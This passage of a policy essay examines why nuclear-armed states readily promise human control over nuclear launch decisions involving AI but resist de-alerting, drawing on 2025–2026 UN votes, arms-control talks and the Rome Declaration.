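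The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. It expresses concern that AI could shorten the time for a response, but does not ask any state to lower its alert level or give up launch on warning. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

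France, Britain and the United States thus voted against a principle that all three had already endorsed. They may have done so because they object to outside supervision. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American warning about "a global governance regime" for AI. But the quote is only indirect evidence, because the American delegation was explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar general resolution a year earlier.

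The Assembly also votes on a resolution about nuclear readiness, "Reducing nuclear danger", which India has sponsored since 1998. It draws attention to hair-trigger alert, and India has used it to argue for de-alerting and de-targeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists that year's General Assembly vote as 124 to 50, with 11 abstentions. The resolution received slightly more support than the one on AI in nuclear command, but more than five times as much opposition. India itself would give up relatively little by de-alerting, given how it stores its warheads.

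General Assembly resolutions do not oblige governments to change their forces, so they are better evidence of what governments are willing to say in public than of how missile crews will act.

### Treaties and talks in 2026

New START, which expired in February 2026, did not restrict alert levels, but a new de-alerting agreement could have borrowed its inspections and regular data exchanges. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the Trump administration promised a new era of multilateral arms control after the treaty ended but by September had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

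As a first step, Kimball proposes freezing the number of strategic launchers held by the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT. He counts fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China including empty silos, and about 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites could verify most of the freeze. It could reopen the talks in which governments might discuss lengthening decision time, though the freeze itself would not lengthen it.

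The NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. Kimball reports that the five nuclear-armed members removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. In October, the UN's disarmament committee approved a broad Japanese resolution that called on the five to meet their obligations under the treaty. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) gives the vote as 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

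Governments are also reluctant to accept binding rules on AI in conventional weapons. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that a week of UN talks in November ended with a promise of more talks within two years. About 100 countries supported rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

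Washington and Beijing have at least begun to talk about AI. Before President Trump met President Xi in September, Kimball urged them to start high-level talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Axios reported afterwards that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the Super Intelligence Dialogue an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

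Both names suggest talks about advanced AI in general. The incident channel could help with a false missile warning only if the people at each end could quickly reach the officers assessing it. The dialogue might be a better place to define what the Lima promise means in practice, starting with which warning software it covers.

### The Rome Declaration

Nobel laureates and specialists who met near Rome in July 2026 asked for much more than these governments have accepted. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, calls on nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and "move away from launch-on-warning and prompt-retaliatory postures". It also calls for fail-safe reviews and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems.

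The declaration has no list of signatories and states that the participants adopted it. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, describes them as more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear specialists from over 30 institutions, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their attendance did not commit their employers, and the declaration binds no government. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its practical value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

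The treaty proposal would need much work. Hardly any government would describe its own use of AI as reckless, so negotiators would have to specify which functions to ban. The requests about alert levels and launch on warning are easier to turn into presidential orders. But those requests take up only part of one sentence in the section on disarmament, and Clarke's report, which quotes the treaty proposal at length, does not mention them.

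Kimball, who spoke at the assembly, calls human control necessary but insufficient, because AI can distort the information and options a leader receives under pressure. He therefore wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and allow independent audits. He also wants them to declare that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

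He spends much of his speech arguing against relying on nuclear deterrence at all, which will put off many of the officials he needs to persuade. But his case against prompt retaliation does not depend on that argument. Winnefeld defended deterrence and still reached a similar conclusion about delaying a response.

### Why human control is easier to promise

Leaders who promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control are keeping a power they already have and want. No nuclear-armed government has publicly said that it wants a machine to choose nuclear war, and France and Britain describe human control as their long-standing policy. De-alerting, by contrast, would require leaders to give up an option and militaries to change their missiles, war plans and crew training.

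The promise also affects every country in the same way, at least on paper, whether it keeps its warheads in silos, on trucks or under the sea. De-alerting affects these forces differently, so negotiators would have to argue about who was giving up more.

Vague wording also makes a promise of human control easier to give. Kimball notes that the nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of human control and have not held sustained talks about how to apply it, so each can conclude that its present arrangements comply. The verification problem that Saltini and Pan raise makes the promise less valuable but also easier to give, because no inspector will ever find a violation. By contrast, a government that agreed to pin open its safety switches would have a specific task to complete, and its rival would want proof that it had done so.

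American officials also object to de-alerting on strategic grounds, because they fear a re-alerting race. Nobody has an equivalent objection to keeping a person in charge, but agreement on human control is limited. The December 2025 vote suggests that several nuclear powers prefer a promise they make and interpret themselves to one that other countries can ask them to account for.

Cost and the difficulty of verification have not always prevented de-alerting. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev took hundreds of missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty, at a time when each believed the other wanted to reduce the danger. The promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches have come in a period of much less trust, and they require almost no trust. A president could keep all of these promises and still order a launch seventeen minutes into a false alarm.
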